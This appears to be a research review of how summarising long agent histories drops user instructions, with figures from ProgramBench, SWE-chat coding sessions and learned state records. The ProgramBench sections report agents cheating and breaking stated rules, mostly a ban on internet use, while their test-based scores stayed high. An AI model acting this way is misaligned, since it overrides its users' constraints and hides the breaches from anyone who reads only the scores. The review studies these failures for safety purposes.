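Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary contained. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the model counted a rule as kept and the researcher didn't, so the table may slightly understate the loss.

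ProgramBench scores a submission by the share of tests it passes, so an agent can lose all three rules without lowering its score. To account for the rules, the researchers rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke one. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task regardless of the number of compactions. The new scores fell from 0.03 below that average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to cheat, and each model had at most three violations at each level of compaction.

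### Constraints in real coding sessions

Benchmarks usually have a fixed goal from the start, whereas real users add instructions as they go. Salle and colleagues therefore studied 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of transcripts of people working with coding agents. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when compaction occurred, then checked whether the next summary conveyed each one.

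The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints, but the losses were uneven.

| Type of constraint | Example | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

With a judge model from a different company, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. The order of process instructions and scope exclusions reversed, but feature requirements were still lost least. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the difference in loss between instructions about what to build and instructions about how to work is more reliable.

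Salle and colleagues attribute this difference to what the agent can recover. If a summary omits a feature the agent has already built, the agent can find it by rereading the code. But the agent can't recover an omitted instruction to leave a file alone, because that file looks like any other on disk. Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the agent's files preserve most of what it needs to score well.

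This explains why losing part of the history often does little harm, but not why the summaries mention features much more often than process instructions. The researchers suggest that this difference arises because a model writing a summary keeps mainly what it needs to continue the task. If both explanations are right, process instructions are both less likely to be in the summary and harder to recover from anywhere else.

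Saving the full history to disk would in principle let an agent recover every instruction, but an agent that doesn't know it has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it. The tests of this method measured only its effect on scores, not whether agents followed the rules.

### Whether missing rules led to violations

Salle and colleagues caution that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules can't explain why an agent started to cheat. They add that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it, in which case cheating would cause the omission. Their detailed results support the claim about timing for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the GPT models. The table shows when each rule-breaking ProgramBench run first broke a rule.

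| First violation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After a summary that kept the rule | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After a summary that omitted it | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the GPT models broke a rule, a summary had usually already omitted it. This doesn't show that the omission caused the violation, because these models' summaries omitted most rules nearly every time. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 91% of the rules on average, so most of its violations would have followed an omission even if omissions had no effect.

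The researchers therefore compared how often agents broke a rule between one compaction and the next, depending on whether the summary had kept the rule. They excluded runs with a violation before the first compaction. All 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet. Agents broke that ban after 1.8% of the summaries that omitted it and 0.9% of those that kept it. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 omitted constraints that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could easily be due to chance.

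With so few violations, these results don't show that omissions are harmless. Chen's experiment with edited summaries remains much stronger evidence that a missing rule can cause a violation, but in that experiment the rule always became relevant again. In the coding sessions, half of the omitted constraints never became relevant again, so losing them had no visible effect in the rest of the session.

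### Learned states for language-model agents

Developers can also replace the history with something more structured than a summary. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, give the agent a short record that a program updates after every step:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is the new record, sₜ₋₁ the old one, oₜ the latest observation and aₜ₋₁ the action that led to it. If the task is to find an object in a simulated house and put it somewhere, the record might list the agent's location, what it is holding and where it has already looked.

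The update rule φ is ordinary Python code, which the researchers found by automated search:

1. A language model proposes a program.
2. The agent attempts a set of training tasks using only the record the program keeps.
3. If it succeeds less than 90% as often as it does with the full history, or the record is too long, a language model compares the attempts and suggests what to change.
4. The search combines and modifies the better programs, preferring those with high success and short records.

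On 254 new household and science tasks, each attempted three times, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the learned record and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +5.3 percentage points, so the researchers found no systematic loss. When the agent kept only as much recent history as would fit in the same space, it succeeded 71.9% of the time. The learned records reduced what the model had to read by up to 71% in the household tasks and 57% in the science tasks. But for two of the ten task types, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

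The researchers also hid parts of the record to see which ones the agent needed. In tasks that required cleaning an object and putting it away, hiding which objects were already clean lowered the success rate from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning until it ran out of steps. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, because the software gives the agent the task instruction separately at every step and never compresses it.

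### What task success would miss

For the same reason, compression in these experiments couldn't have removed a side constraint stated in the task instruction, but it could have removed one that appeared later, among the observations. If the agent found a note with an instruction to keep a certain drawer closed, then forgot the note and opened the drawer, the run would still count as a complete success as long as the agent put the mug on the right shelf.

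The search would even favour forgetting the note. It tries to maximise

success rate − 0.0005 × average number of tokens the agent reads

If the note takes up 20 tokens of the record at every step, dropping it raises this score by 0.01, the same gain as succeeding at one more task in a hundred. A record sufficient for a reward based only on completion may not be sufficient if the reward also counts the drawer.

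Chittepu and colleagues discuss a stricter standard that could detect the loss. It would require the agent to choose each action with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full history, so an agent that normally kept the drawer closed but opened it after forgetting the note would fail. They reject this standard because a task can have many good solutions, and because it is difficult to apply to a model whose workings they can't see. They also prove that their looser standard never requires a longer record than the strict one, and may allow a shorter one. Some of the space saved could come from discarding information about how to do the task.

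A reward that penalised opening the drawer would also work, as long as some training tasks gave the agent a reason to open it. A developer can also read the finished program and check whether it has anywhere to store such a rule. That is easier than checking every summary a model writes, but the developer still has to think of the rule.

### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

In real coding sessions, 81% of constraints survived, while 17% survived in Wang and colleagues' controlled tests. These figures are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different instructions under different conditions.

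Wang and colleagues normally put the rule at the start of the history, where summaries are most likely to omit it, while users of coding agents can state a constraint at any point, including just before compaction. The inserted rules also all concerned how to behave, and often had little to do with the surrounding work. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which are part of the work itself. Among process instructions and scope exclusions alone, about 64% survived.

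The systems also differed, since the coding sessions came from Claude Code, a commercial product, while the 17% comes mostly from open-weight models and methods that write no summary. In the same controlled tests, GPT-5.4-mini with the structured prompt kept more than 81% of the rules in two of the three kinds of history. Every method also lost most of the constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, so realism alone doesn't explain the gap.

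The 81% survival rate is for a single compaction. On ProgramBench, 69% of the rules were in the first summary but only 36% were in the tenth, so a user session with many compactions will probably end with fewer than 81% of its instructions remaining.
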